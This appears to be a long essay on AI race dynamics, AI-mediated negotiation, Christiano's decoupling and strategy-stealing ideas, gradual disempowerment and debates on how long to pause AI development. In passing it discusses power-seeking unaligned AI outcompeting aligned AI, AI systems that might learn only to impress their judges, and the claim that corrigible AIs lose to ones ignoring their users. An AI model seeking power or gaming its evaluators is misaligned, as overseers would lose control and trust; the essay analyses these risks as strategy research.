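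In the two-player company races in *Humans Are More Diverse*, the share of unsafe choices in the first five rounds ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with humans at 56%. In larger races, the researchers also told the models about the executive in charge, whose attitude to risk varied. When GPT-5-nano was in the lead, it made the unsafe choice about 6% of the time for the most cautious executives and 63% of the time for the boldest. The same model gave careful and careless clients very different help, much as the pessimistic case predicts.

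These choices may not reflect much strategic thought. When the researchers tested a small, older model on the game, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but calculated only 17% of the expected payoffs correctly. Stronger models would presumably do better at the arithmetic, but the result is a reason not to treat every choice in such a game as considered advice.

Governments could avoid some contradictory advice if they all used the same model, but they would then share its mistakes. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), which simulated bargaining over Greenland, found that models' behaviour depended partly on where they came from, and warns that an advisory system built on a single company's models would concentrate one geopolitical bias. Several independent advisers who agreed would be more convincing than one adviser that everybody consulted.

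None of these experiments tested Goldhaber's central claim, because no player knew what advice its rival had received. Researchers could give both sides of an assurance game the same adviser, tell only half the pairs that they shared it, and see whether the informed pairs cooperated more often.

### Negotiators that can forget

Rivals who want a deal may still be unable to negotiate one without revealing secrets. To agree on how long each should wait, two governments might have to disclose how advanced their unreleased models are. If the talks failed, a government that had learned how small its lead was might cut its precautions to stay ahead. Both governments would foresee this and say little, so they might never find an agreement that suited them both.

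AI delegates could avoid the problem by forgetting what they hear. *NDAI Agreements* (2025) applies this approach to an inventor and an investor. The inventor can't sell an idea without describing it, but once the investor has heard the description, he can use the idea without paying. In the paper's proposal, each sends an AI agent to negotiate inside secure hardware that hides the conversation from everyone outside. The system releases the contract if the agents agree and otherwise deletes everything, so the inventor's agent can describe the idea in full.

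*Conditional Recall* (2025) explains that human negotiators can't do the same because a person can't prove that he has forgotten something. A computer program could also keep a hidden copy, so the arrangement needs technology that makes copying impossible. For a deal between the United States and China, both governments would have to trust the same hardware, and each would probably suspect the other of tampering with it.

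The terms of a deal can also reveal private information. If one side accepts a much smaller share than expected, its rival may guess that the side accepting less is further behind than it seemed. Secrecy also doesn't make the delegates truthful. A delegate could exaggerate its country's progress to get better terms, and the system would then delete the evidence.

Current models also struggle to tell whether a conversation is really private. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, had ten models act for an inventor and scored how much they disclosed on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.30 when the prompt described the setting as not secure and 0.45 when it described the setting as secure. Adding a technical check that the system had passed raised the average only to 0.47, so the models hardly distinguished proof of safety from an assurance. A failed check cut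 the average to 0.09.

The results behind these averages differed greatly between models. After a passed check, Claude Sonnet 4.6 disclosed more than twice as much as before, while GPT-4o disclosed about 71% less. In an earlier trial with the board game *Diplomacy*, Bottazzi and Park expected private talks with guaranteed deletion to help models form alliances. Instead, the models exchanged fewer messages and formed fewer, weaker alliances. The technology can work only if the delegates use it properly, which these models failed to do.

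### Do mediated agreements last?

AI can already help people find common ground. The Habermas Machine, an AI mediator from Google DeepMind, collects a group's opinions and drafts statements that all its members might support. One language model writes the drafts, and another predicts how strongly people will endorse them. The participants then criticise the result, and the system revises it. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% of participants preferred the AI's statements. According to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), the system outperformed human mediators, and the groups were less divided afterwards.

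However, agreement is not always the right aim. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* also cites the objection that a system designed to produce consensus may conflict with the purpose of deliberation, which should leave people free to work out their own views. A mediator that pushes too hard for agreement might also find wording that each government can sign because each understands it differently. The dispute would then return as soon as one of them acted on its own interpretation.

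Angry disputes are harder to settle than differences of opinion. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) asked 164 people to play online sellers arguing over a basketball jersey with a buyer played by an AI. Both sides had posted bad reviews of each other. Some pairs had an AI mediator, some had a human mediator without special training, and some had none. The mediators could see what each side cared about most, so they could suggest trades, such as a refund for removing a review.

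The AI mediators reduced negative emotions more than the human ones and suggested more trade-offs. Talks broke down in 47.3% of the disputes with an AI mediator, 54.2% of those with no mediator and 58.0% of those with a human one. With only about 55 disputes in each group, differences of this size could easily be due to chance. The human mediators were also novices, and experienced ones might have done much better.

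Hale and Gratch measured whether people reached a deal, and nobody had a chance to break one. The sellers earned bonuses based on the terms they agreed, and then the experiment ended. Two governments that agreed to pause AI development would have to keep honouring the agreement, perhaps for years, while their advisers got better at finding ways around it.

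## Could people compete through their AIs and reflect afterwards?

Rivals who can't agree to stop competing might still be able to let their AI systems compete for them. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, suggests that people do this, think for as long as they need, and then decide what to do with whatever the systems have gained. If this works, a careful government can take time to reflect without needing a treaty or losing ground to a careless one.

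Christiano calls this decoupling, because it keeps the results of deliberation independent of the results of competition. He counts learning about the world, talking to other people and settling disagreements with them as deliberation, and making money, running political campaigns and fighting wars as competition. He worries that competition pushes people to become the kind of people who can win a fight, and to delegate to whichever AI is available first.

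### How decoupling would work

Christiano gives the example of two rivals, Alice and Bob. Without AI, they could fight now and plan to reflect later, but years of fighting would change them both and so partly determine what they went on to think.

People could leave the competition to aligned AI, which Christiano described on the AI safety podcast AXRP (2021) as AI that is trying to do what its user wants. Alice could give such a system control of her resources, and it would invest her money, protect her and fight Bob's system if it had to. Bob could do the same. Before long, the AIs would be doing so much that anything Alice or Bob added would hardly matter, so both could stop thinking about the competition. Alice might spend twenty years reading, arguing with friends and changing her mind. Once she knew what she wanted, she would tell her AI, and it would use the resources for that.

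For this to work, Alice's AI has to compete about as well as Bob's and shield her from the effects of the competition. If it does both, her conclusions won't depend much on what the AIs did in the meantime.

A pause is a special case of decoupling, in which deliberation finishes before competition starts. Christiano thinks a pause would be hard to achieve, because Alice and Bob would have to halt fighting and any economic development that might later give one of them an advantage. A pause can also shift the balance of power. If Alice's strength lies in her AI systems, stopping makes them worth less, which gives her a reason to refuse. Christiano doesn't dismiss the idea, but he considers it uncertain and distant enough that people probably need a stopgap. Decoupling has the advantage that Alice can start without Bob's consent.

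Competing through AIs would also leave time for the slow human part of deliberation. Consultations and votes that take 14 months would normally be far too slow for a government with a three-month lead, but they would do little harm if its AI defended the lead in the meantime. Alice also still reaches her own conclusions, unlike a government that lets AI do its thinking.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

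Decoupling fails if Alice's AI competes less effectively than an AI that answers to nobody. It therefore relies on the assumption, set out in Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that captures a similar amount of flexible influence. Flexible influence means resources, such as money or computing power, that their owner can later use for almost any purpose.

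The name "strategy-stealing" comes from game theory. In some symmetrical games, mathematicians can prove that the second player has no winning strategy, because the first player could make a harmless opening move and then use the same strategy. Christiano suggests that the contest for the future is roughly symmetrical too. In *Can goodness compete?*, Carlsmith imagines a utilitarian competing with an AI that wants only paperclips. Both gather resources in the same way and differ only in what they finally build.

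Suppose ten equally powerful groups compete and three of them are reflective. If each reflective group can do whatever the careless groups do, it should expect to keep its tenth of the power, so the three together should keep 30%. But copying doesn't fully protect a minority, because the other seven groups could combine against the three, which can't form an equally large coalition.

Christiano gives several reasons why the assumption may fail. Alignment may be hard. In the worst case, Alice's best way to compete is to build an AI that seeks power for itself, and she ends up competing with it as well as with Bob. People also want to spend some of their resources on living well now, while an AI whose goals concern only the distant future can invest everything. Some people may also give their resources to an unaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time.

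### Small costs that compound

Christiano wrote that caring less about the long term might give unaligned AI a one-time advantage, without changing the basic dynamics. An example with invented numbers shows why it matters whether a disadvantage happens once or every year. A reflective group starts with 30% of the world's resources, and its rivals double their resources every year.

| Share held by the reflective group | It also doubles every year | It misses one year's growth, then doubles | It grows by 90% a year |
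|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| After 10 years | 30% | 18% | 20% |
| After 30 years | 30% | 18% | 8% |
| After 50 years | 30% | 18% | 3% |

If the group misses a whole year of growth, it loses much of its share, but the share then stops falling. If it instead grows at 90% a year rather than 100%, its share keeps shrinking, and after 14 years it has lost more than it would have from the missed year.

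Members of the slower group might not mind, since after ten years they are about 600 times richer than when they started. They have lost very little if they only want good lives for themselves and their children, but they have lost a lot if they hoped to influence what happens to the other galaxies.

Under decoupling, time spent thinking doesn't have to slow the group's growth at all, because the AIs keep working. But reflection can lead people to give up something profitable. If Alice's adviser concludes that a certain kind of digital worker probably suffers, she can't postpone the question until the competition is over, since her AI may have created billions of them by then. If she forbids their use and Bob doesn't, the last column of the table describes her situation.

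Carlsmith lists other disadvantages of this kind. Good agents may refuse to lie or steal, and they may put more resources into preventing accidental changes to their values. Each time Alice's AI designs a successor, it has to check that the new system still works for her. A rival that doesn't care what values its successors have can skip the check and release the next version sooner.

The hardest case for Carlsmith is an agent that values only growth. It might burn nearly all of a new galaxy to travel 1% faster to the next one. Nobody who wants to use galaxies for anything besides growth can copy that strategy, because almost nothing would be left to use. Carlsmith would prevent such agents from arising or growing powerful. He finds this frightening too, since it requires a lot of central control, and the people who get that control may not use it as he hopes.

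### Can an AI compete for someone who is still thinking?

In the comments on Christiano's post, Wei Dai questioned whether people should pursue strategy-stealing. He said it makes sense as a goal only if it isn't too hard to achieve and if flexible influence would get people most of what they really want. Flexible influence might not do that if time matters, for example because some opportunities disappear while people deliberate. Christiano replied that he had meant the strategy-stealing assumption as a premise for arguments about particular AI designs, and agreed that the goal needed a better name.

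Dai also called the treatment of long-term preferences "too glib", because Alice might realise after twenty years of thought that she should have cared far more about the distant future. Her early spending would then have been a mistake, and even a one-time disadvantage could mean losing much of the universe's potential value. Christiano didn't dispute this. He said he was worried about people failing to understand or care about the long term, and about AI giving them new opportunities to mess it up.

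Dai's deepest objection is that corrigible AIs, which accept correction from people, are at a competitive disadvantage. If Alice's AI defers to her mistakes, it will do worse than an AI that ignores its user's mistakes, especially when rivals are looking for mistakes to exploit. Alice also can't copy a strategy that is too subtle for her to understand.

Christiano answered that Alice does not have to choose the strategy. She tells the AI to make money and keep her in control of it, or just to acquire influence she can use later, rather than giving an instruction as specific as starting a car company. The AI then works out which resources are worth having, with all the relevant knowledge an unaligned rival would have. Dai objected that Christiano's earlier writing had described AI systems serving much narrower wishes, such as scheduling an appointment for Tuesday. Christiano said these descriptions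 applied to a step in training rather than to the finished system, and that by short-term preferences he meant what the user would prefer on reflection.

Another commenter, riceissa, listed six ways a preference could be short-term or long-term, and pointed out that people would disagree with their more reflective selves about many things. An AI that serves the reflective Alice may therefore make the present Alice unhappy. Christiano replied that the AI should satisfy her actual preferences, and that idealised reflection is just the best method anyone can hope to find for capturing them.

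His answer works reasonably well for money and computer chips, which are useful for almost any purpose. It works less well when an opportunity to gain influence forces a choice between values. If Bob offers a profitable alliance on condition that digital workers never get legal rights, Alice's AI has to guess what she would think about a question she has barely begun to consider. One reader of Christiano's proposal similarly objected that in a strange enough situation, neither Alice nor her AI may know what she intends. Finding out requires more deliberation, which decoupling was supposed to keep separate from the competition. The reader expected such situations to recur, because rivals gain by doing things their opponents never imagined.

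Alice could try to settle the main questions in advance, but then she would have to do some of her reflection before the competition instead of afterwards.

### Persuasion

Alice's AI can guard her house and her bank account, but Christiano thinks she still has to talk to people in order to deliberate. Other people know things that she doesn't, and contact with them helps keep her sane. She and Bob also have to talk to each other if they want to resolve their differences.

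Those conversations also let Bob manipulate her by choosing what to tell her and playing on her fears. Her AI will eventually do whatever she decides, so if he changes her mind, he could gain everything it has accumulated without his own AI having to defeat it.

A large market for this kind of influence already exists. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* puts spending on propaganda at perhaps ten billion dollars a year and on digital advertising at hundreds of billions. Advertisers can quickly test which messages work, and AI could write a different one for each person. People might protect themselves by becoming more stubborn, but then they would resist good arguments too, and Alice could finish twenty years of deliberation with the same opinions she started with.

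Her AI could screen her conversations for manipulation, but it would then be deciding which arguments she hears. Somebody would have to tell it how to distinguish manipulation from honest persuasion, and effectiveness alone couldn't be the test, because Bob's most effective argument might also be a good one.

Both of them have a new reason to hurry, because whoever becomes smarter first can manipulate the other. Alice may therefore feel pressure to rely on AI systems before she trusts them, even if she would prefer to go slowly.

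Christiano considers letting Alice and Bob deliberate apart, perhaps for a very long time. But then they can't really learn from each other, and either might become hostile, making it hard to negotiate in good faith when they meet again. They could instead agree not to race ahead or use certain kinds of manipulation, but that requires Bob's consent, and much of the appeal of decoupling was that Alice wouldn't need it. Christiano acknowledges that alignment doesn't solve the problem of persuasion, and he doesn't expect people to be able to decouple deliberation from competition completely.

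### Threats from people with less to lose

A threat works best when the person making it would suffer little from carrying it out, or doesn't care. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of a group that has engineered bioweapons and is unhinged enough to release them despite the risk to itself. A group that values many human lives, including its own members', can't credibly make the same threat, so this is another strategy that careful people can't copy.

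Suppose that a pathogen would destroy 80% of what Alice values but only 5% of what Bob values. If Alice is certain that Bob will release it unless she meets his demand, she is better off giving up anything less than 80% of what she values. Making the same threat to Bob would get her very little, because he would give up at most 5% of what he values, and he probably wouldn't believe her.

Aligned AI doesn't remove the asymmetry. It could develop vaccines and build shelters, but Alice's AI has to protect a frail human body, while an unaligned AI may not need any people to survive. Carlsmith lists this among the ways strategy-stealing might fail.

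AI might help Alice to refuse. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that advanced AI could let people make irrevocable commitments, such as a promise to retaliate even if doing so hurts them too. Alice could have her AI commit to never giving in, so that Bob would gain nothing by threatening her. But Bob could also commit to carrying out his threat if she refuses. Each would want to commit first, so Alice might need to make her commitment long before she had finished reflecting.

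### First claims in space

Some resources go permanently to whoever takes them first. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the settlement of space to the growth of Russia, which expanded its territory about 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly because it had better weapons than its neighbours. Russia is still powerful today, largely because it kept so much of that land. Space has far more resources to take, and a country that captured much of the Sun's energy output could dominate the others without attacking them or even making them poorer.

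Alice's AI could join the race for her by claiming asteroids and nearby stars before she decided what to do with them. This might work well at the nearest stars, since a message sent twenty years after a probe would arrive about twenty years after it did. But because the universe is expanding, the most distant settlements would end up too far apart ever to communicate. Alice's probes to those places would have to leave with their final instructions, or with some way of working them out alone.

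Christiano was optimistic when a reader asked him about this. He estimated that each year of delay in settling space would reduce the future's value by about a billionth. If that is right, even a thousand years of reflection would reduce it by only about a millionth. But the loss would be that small only if everybody waited, because someone who waited alone could lose all the nearby stars to others.

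Christiano expects strong coordination between the world's powers, and rules other than first come, first served before large-scale settlement begins. When the reader pointed out that biological humans deliberate slowly, Christiano said he had imagined them taking ten years or more, perhaps up to a generation, and admitted this might not be realistic. His best guess was that people would first reach quick agreements to protect those who wanted to take longer, though he thought something else was more likely to happen.

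Those agreements, whether they divided up claims or temporarily banned interstellar missions, would let Alice reflect without falling behind. Otherwise, her AI would have to race for territory before she knew whether she wanted anybody to settle it. So in space, decoupling seems to depend on the kind of agreement it was meant to make unnecessary.

### When society no longer needs people

Alice might lose her influence even if her AI remains perfectly loyal and nobody attacks her. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well today partly because they need people to function. In the United States, workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy. A government funded by taxes on its citizens' work has a reason to keep them healthy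 and listen to them. It would have much less reason if most of its revenue came from taxes on AI companies' profits.

Competition speeds up this process. A company that insists on close human supervision may lose to one that lets AI make its decisions, and people who expect AI to replace them have less reason to spend years learning a profession. Kulveit and colleagues expect the effects to spread from one part of society to another. Companies that get rich by replacing workers can use the money to influence laws and public opinion, which makes it easier to replace more workers.

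Competing through AIs and reflecting afterwards relies on institutions that the competition could weaken. Alice's AI may look after her shares faithfully, but they are worth something only as long as courts and governments respect her ownership. Her AI can argue and lobby for her, but other people's AIs can do the same for them.

Most people would also have few resources for an AI to use on their behalf. The strategy-stealing assumption concerns groups with similar resources, and many people's main resource is their own labour. Once AI does the same work more cheaply, their labour loses most of its value, and a loyal AI with nothing to invest can't do much for its owner. Somebody would have to give these people a share of the wealth before decoupling could give them any influence over the future.

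Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between relative and absolute disempowerment. In the relative kind, people stay rich while their share of economic influence shrinks, as happened to the group in the table that ended up with 3%. In the absolute kind, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until they struggle to afford necessities.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, finds such scenarios unlikely because hardly anyone in them fights back. He says Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that worsens the problem but leave out feedback that would slow it down. In his view, people have always interpreted new technologies, organised against some of them and changed how societies used them. He expects the prospect of very powerful AI to cause serious conflict, possibly before the AI exists.

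He is probably right about the resistance, and it might save some institutions. But Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice the process and stop it. They argue that companies and governments would by then have more reason to get around public opposition and more power to do so. Resistance in one country might also put that country at a disadvantage against countries that kept replacing people. And a period of mass protest and political conflict would not give Alice a quiet time to work out what she wants.

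### Competition as a check on bad reasoning

Christiano worries that if decoupling succeeds, and people's resources no longer depend on how they think, those who think badly will keep as much influence as everyone else. Someone might decide never to consider what to do with her share. A community might develop such poor habits of reasoning that it reached insane conclusions and devoted enormous resources to them. A careless person, given enough time, might build a misaligned AI or drive himself mad. Normally these people would lose influence to more sensible rivals. With decoupling, everyone else could only wait for them to come to their senses, which Christiano finds a bit scary.

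MacAskill and Moorhouse give historical examples of how far false beliefs can spread, such as the belief in witches that led to tens of thousands of executions in early modern Europe. They say such beliefs have been limited partly because they get in the way of practical survival, and that this limit could weaken as AI makes people's success less dependent on what they believe.

Dai is more worried than Christiano. He suggests that modern standards of reasoning spread largely because societies that adopted them conquered others, or became rich enough to be imitated. He thinks that without that pressure, standards might drift like fashions, because people often hold beliefs to show which group they belong to. He also asks what would happen to public discussion once AI took over the competition. People now think and argue partly to win status, jobs and allies, and he doesn't know what would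 motivate them if they no longer had to compete for these things themselves.

Christiano replied that he saw little evidence of societies getting permanently stuck in bad reasoning. Dai conceded that he had no direct evidence of this, but pointed to a recent decline he had seen around him, including among people he used to consider sensible.

Dai guessed that bad deliberation would destroy more than half of the future's potential value. Christiano guessed that mistakes the wisest people alive today could avoid would destroy about 10%, and that harder ones would destroy another 10%. He thought competition might prevent about half of the easier mistakes and few of the harder ones. On his figures, shielding everybody from competition would lose about 5% of the future's value. Neither had data for these guesses, but the guesses differ enough to affect whether decoupling looks attractive.

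*Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* (2025) makes a broader case for competition. Millidge, an AI researcher, argues that kindness, friendship and a sense of justice evolved because groups that cooperate beat those that don't. He expects values to drift when competition relaxes, mostly towards things nobody would endorse. But he says competition produces cooperation only under certain conditions. For instance, the competitors must have roughly equal power, meet repeatedly and remember how others behaved. A race that ends with one side permanently in charge would not meet those conditions for long.

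Competition also corrects only the mistakes that make people lose power. A country will fall behind if it is wrong about how to build reactors, but it may not if it is wrong about how to treat its digital workers. Competition is therefore much better at correcting engineering mistakes than ethical ones, and Alice is mainly trying to work out ethics.

Christiano would like to keep some of the discipline of competition without the danger. People who are deliberating could look for choices that would make them lose in open competition, then consider carefully whether they still endorse those choices. Countries could compete to be good places to live instead of fighting wars. He is also inclined to restrict some of the binding commitments that AI might make possible, so that people who have reasoned badly can't make their conclusions permanent. That restriction would need careful wording, because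 a binding commitment might also be Alice's best defence against Bob's threats.

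## How much time for reflection is worth having?

Rivals who agree to slow down have to decide for how long. If a few extra months would prevent the worst mistakes, a developer with a lead could slow down for part of that time on its own, and two governments could perhaps arrange the rest. If it would take decades, the agreement would have to survive several changes of leadership in every country it depended on.

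In October 2025, MacAskill and Wei Dai disagreed on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, about how much time for reflection is worth having. Both want AI development to slow down, but they have very different ideas of what a short slowdown would achieve.

### Months or decades

Dai began with problems that would remain even if AI never took over. He thinks people probably won't solve all of them without a long pause, perhaps of several decades. Treating AI systems well may require understanding consciousness. Protecting people from AI-powered manipulation may require a theory of what makes a philosophical argument good, and philosophers have worked on comparable questions for decades without settling them. The economics of advanced AI may also favour concentrated power so strongly that no good solution exists.

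MacAskill argued that the question should be how much good each extra stretch of time does, not whether people could solve these problems in time. In his view, the value of a slowdown grows at most logarithmically with the length of the intelligence explosion, so each doubling adds no more than the one before. Stretching the explosion from six months to a year is then worth at least as much as stretching it from ten years to twenty, and is far easier to arrange.

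He expects the returns to diminish even faster than that, because researchers tend to make the easiest progress first, and more time adds nothing once they have completely solved a problem. A short pause would also give people time to get over their surprise and start moving towards what MacAskill calls viatopia, a society well placed to reach a very good future. But similar momentum can be dangerous. In *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, MacAskill (2025) warns that leaders who entrench their power briefly may use that time to entrench it for longer.

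Dai gave three reasons why a long pause might be worth disproportionately more than a short one. The first is that humanity may have to solve several problems, and failing at any one of them could lose most of the future's value. He illustrated this with a formula for the chance of solving one problem, f(*x*) = 1 − 1/2^(1 + *x*/10). He didn't give units, but if *x* is in years, the chance of failure starts at one half and halves every ten years. If there are four problems, the chance of solving them all is the fourth power of f(*x*).

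| Time available | Chance of solving one problem | Chance of solving all four |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 6% |
| 10 years | 75% | 32% |
| 20 years | 88% | 59% |
| 30 years | 94% | 77% |

With one problem, each decade adds half as much as the decade before. With four, the first decade adds 25 percentage points, the second adds 27 and the third adds 19. While the chance of solving each problem is low, improving one chance does little good because another problem will probably go unsolved anyway. With four problems, each additional year is worth more than the last until year ten, and less after that. With eight, the returns would start to diminish in year 20.

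Using the fourth power assumes that the problems are independent, so solving one doesn't make another easier. That may be too pessimistic. If the same philosophical skills would help with consciousness, manipulation and the other problems, people who could solve one might well solve them all, and the figures in the right-hand column would be closer to those in the middle one.

The speed of progress matters more than the number of problems. The next table shows how many percentage points two different extensions would add to the chance of success.

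| | From six months to a year | From ten years to twenty |
|---|---|---|
| One problem, with the chance of failure halving every ten years | 1.6 | 12.5 |
| Four problems, halving every ten years | 1.0 | 27 |
| Four problems, halving every year | 14 | 0.2 |

On MacAskill's view, the first extension should be worth at least as much as the second. In the top row it is worth less, even though there is only one problem and the returns diminish from the start, because six months is too short to matter much if progress takes decades. In the bottom row, where research goes ten times as fast, nearly all the gains come early and the second decade is almost worthless.

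The disagreement is largely about whether AI can speed up moral and philosophical work as much as it speeds up everything else. MacAskill suggests training AI systems specifically for these problems, so that they start making progress months earlier than they otherwise would. Dai thinks this could backfire badly, because the systems might only learn to impress their human judges. Deliberation steps that must happen at human pace would also keep the halving time from falling very far.

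Dai's second reason is that a long pause would leave time to enhance human intelligence. Each new generation of enhanced people might work on the problems much faster than the one before, so the later decades of a pause would be the most productive. The pause would have to be very long, since each generation would need to grow up first.

His third reason is a threshold effect. At some point humanity might understand its situation well enough to make roughly the right decision about AI, such as refusing to proceed until the risk is acceptable. The last bit of effort to reach that point would be enormously valuable, while a pause that ended just before it might achieve little. Nobody knows where the threshold is, but it could be only a year away, in which case a short pause would bring a large benefit for a small sacrifice.

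### What each view implies for policy

Suppose the transition will leave six months for reflection unless campaigners secure an agreement to lengthen it. They can work for an agreement that extends this to a year, with a 90% chance of getting it, or for one that extends it to twenty years, with a 10% chance. Under MacAskill's logarithm, the first option is worth 0.9 doublings on average and the second only about 0.5. Under Dai's formula with four problems, the first adds about 0.9 percentage points to the chance of success and the second about five. Campaigners who accept MacAskill's logarithm should therefore work for the one-year extension, while those who accept Dai's formula should work for the twenty-year one.

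If MacAskill is right, agreements that governments might accept could capture much of the value. He also mentions measures besides slowing down, such as AI systems that refuse to help with a coup because they follow the law, audits for hidden backdoors in models, and efforts to make sure the most important decision-makers listen to what AI finds out. Dai worries that people who build careers on such measures will become attached to them and overrate them, which would make it harder to agree on a long pause later. He also asks what happens if leaders can't or shouldn't trust the AI's findings.

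Neither view is a reason to turn down a short pause. Even on Dai's figures, going from six months to a year raises the chance of solving all four problems from about 7% to 8%, and people could use the year to negotiate for more. The two views differ on what people should do when the year ends, since MacAskill would find each extension harder to justify than the last, whereas Dai would think the most valuable years were still to come.

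MacAskill's curve seems more plausible for problems that people already know how to work on, such as checking models for backdoors, and Dai's for questions like the nature of consciousness, where nobody can say what progress would look like. I think the second kind matters more here because it includes most of what people would want a long reflection for. But a claim that twenty years would be enough has the least support for these questions.

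### Could a long reflection do harm?

In *Long reflection is crazy bad idea*, the economist Robin Hanson (2021) argues that more time could be worse than useless. He points out that irreversible change happens every day. People make many small choices that push in the same direction, and within a few decades these can add up to something that would cost an enormous amount to undo. For example, no government ever held a single vote on whether to build cities around the car. Preventing this sort of change for centuries would take much more intrusive coordination than preventing nuclear war or a pandemic, and Hanson thinks it would require a world government.

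Hanson also doubts that the reflection would ever end. People would grow up in a static world devoted to discussing values, and many would come to see this as the proper way to live. If ending the period required a strong consensus, a small group could veto every attempt. He quotes another critic, Felix Stocker, who asks why people who had managed to do philosophy together for 10,000 years would want to stop.

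In *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, a discussion of the post, one commenter agreed that a long reflection sounded rather dystopian but thought the alternatives were worse, including the future in Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, where copies of human brains run on computers and compete for work. The commenter added that most of human history was extremely static compared with the last two centuries, so people may be better suited to a static life than Hanson thinks. Hanson replied that he would prefer an unconstrained Age of Em to an eternal long reflection, and that it probably contains more of what he values than today's world does. They therefore disagree partly about what a good future is, which is a question the long reflection is meant to answer.

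Toby Ord says that Hanson is attacking a straw man. In the comments on Dai's *The Long (Self-)Correction* (2026), Ord writes that neither he nor MacAskill ever proposed banning all new technologies and choices until the reflection is over. Only radical steps would be postponed, such as building superintelligence or spreading humanity across the galaxy. People could take some of those steps during the reflection, once they had established that the risk was low or had found a safer version. Ord imagines a process with no formal structure, something like the past three thousand years of philosophy, politics, religion and civil society, which he credits with dramatic moral progress. Ideally it would last thousands of years. He treats millions as an upper limit, after which delay would start to lose an appreciable fraction of the future.

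This brings Ord and Hanson closer together than their language suggests. Hanson allows that it might be possible to slow change in a few limited areas for limited times, to give people longer to think about especially important decisions. Ord also has in mind slowing change in a few limited areas, but for very long times. A twenty-year ban on superintelligence would fit both descriptions.

But Ord's reply doesn't fully answer Hanson's point about small changes. If ordinary life goes on for a thousand years, fashions, technologies and institutions will keep changing what people value, and some of those changes will be irreversible. People would have to either stop them, which leads back to Hanson's world government, or accept that drift might settle part of the outcome before they can settle it through reflection. Ord seems willing to accept that risk. He expects most traps to develop slowly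 enough for people to notice and avoid them.

### Does moral progress need material progress?

Other critics fear that the long reflection would turn into a great stagnation, in which people became worse at thinking despite having more time for it. Dai and Christiano discussed much the same worry about shielding people from competition. War and business reward habits that moral reasoning also needs, such as following an argument to an unwelcome conclusion, even though they don't reward moral insight directly.

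An end to growth could also make moral arguments less honest. In a growing economy, most people can become better off without taking from others. In a stagnant one, a group that wants more has to get it from others, and a good way to do that is to convince everybody that it deserves more. People would then make many moral arguments whose conclusions they had chosen in advance.

MacAskill has suggested some protections, including cultural diversity, fairly free migration, and norms against lying and brainwashing. Migration gives useful evidence because people who move to another society show which one they prefer. But this evidence can mislead, because a society that raised no children could spend the savings on comfort and attract migrants from one that did, even though it could not survive without those migrants. MacAskill also wants to stop any one country from becoming powerful enough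 to conquer the rest, possibly by limiting its population. A popular country that reached the limit would have to turn people away, and migration would then no longer show where people wanted to live.

Ord's version of the reflection would allow growth on Earth and probably around the Sun, so the strength of this objection depends on how long the reflection lasts. Suppose an economy already uses all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and its energy use grows by 2% a year. After two centuries it would use about 50 times as much, still a tiny fraction of the Sun's output. After roughly 1,090 years it would need all of that output, and its energy use would have to stop growing unless people left for other stars. A pause of decades wouldn't cause this kind of stagnation, but a reflection lasting ten thousand years probably would.

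### The cost to people now alive

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If superintelligence could cure the diseases that kill most of them, a ten-year delay would lead to hundreds of millions of deaths that it could have prevented. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks how long people who already exist should want to wait, considering only their interests. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, and rejects the common comparison to Russian roulette.

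His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He assumes people have an average of 40 years left without it. With it, they would face the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for the rest of their lives, and so live about 1,400 more years on average. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below about 97%.

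Almost nobody faces that choice, since people can also wait while researchers make AI safer. In Bostrom's second model the risk starts at *p* and falls at a constant rate *r*. People die at a rate *m*₀ (1/40 a year) before the launch and *m*₁ (1/1,400) after a successful one. The wait that gives people the longest expected lives is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. Suppose the risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting a year reduces it by two percentage points. But about 2.5% of people die during that year, and 80% of them would have survived an immediate launch, so waiting also costs about two points. The gain and the loss nearly cancel, and the best wait is only eight months.

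| Yearly fall in the risk | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The waiting times in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* are mostly short. If safety research goes slowly, people gain little by waiting, and if it goes quickly, they soon have most of what it can offer. The results also depend on how much people care about the distant future. With a risk of 50% that falls by 1% a year, Bostrom finds no reason to wait if people value all years of life equally. If they value each year 3% less than the one before, the best wait is 29 years, because the promised centuries of extra life count for much less.

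Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have built a dangerously capable system and can study it directly. He therefore suggests moving quickly to that point and then pausing briefly before full deployment, usually for months or a few years, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The old, the sick and the very poor have more reason to hurry than the young and comfortable, and a policy that gave priority to the worst off would also favor moving faster.

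In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as mostly supporting a rush to superintelligence, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom does say his models don't imply any particular policy. He has also said he is defending their moral standpoint only as one consideration among several, not as the correct one. Many people would accept some extra risk of dying if it gave their children and grandchildren a better chance.

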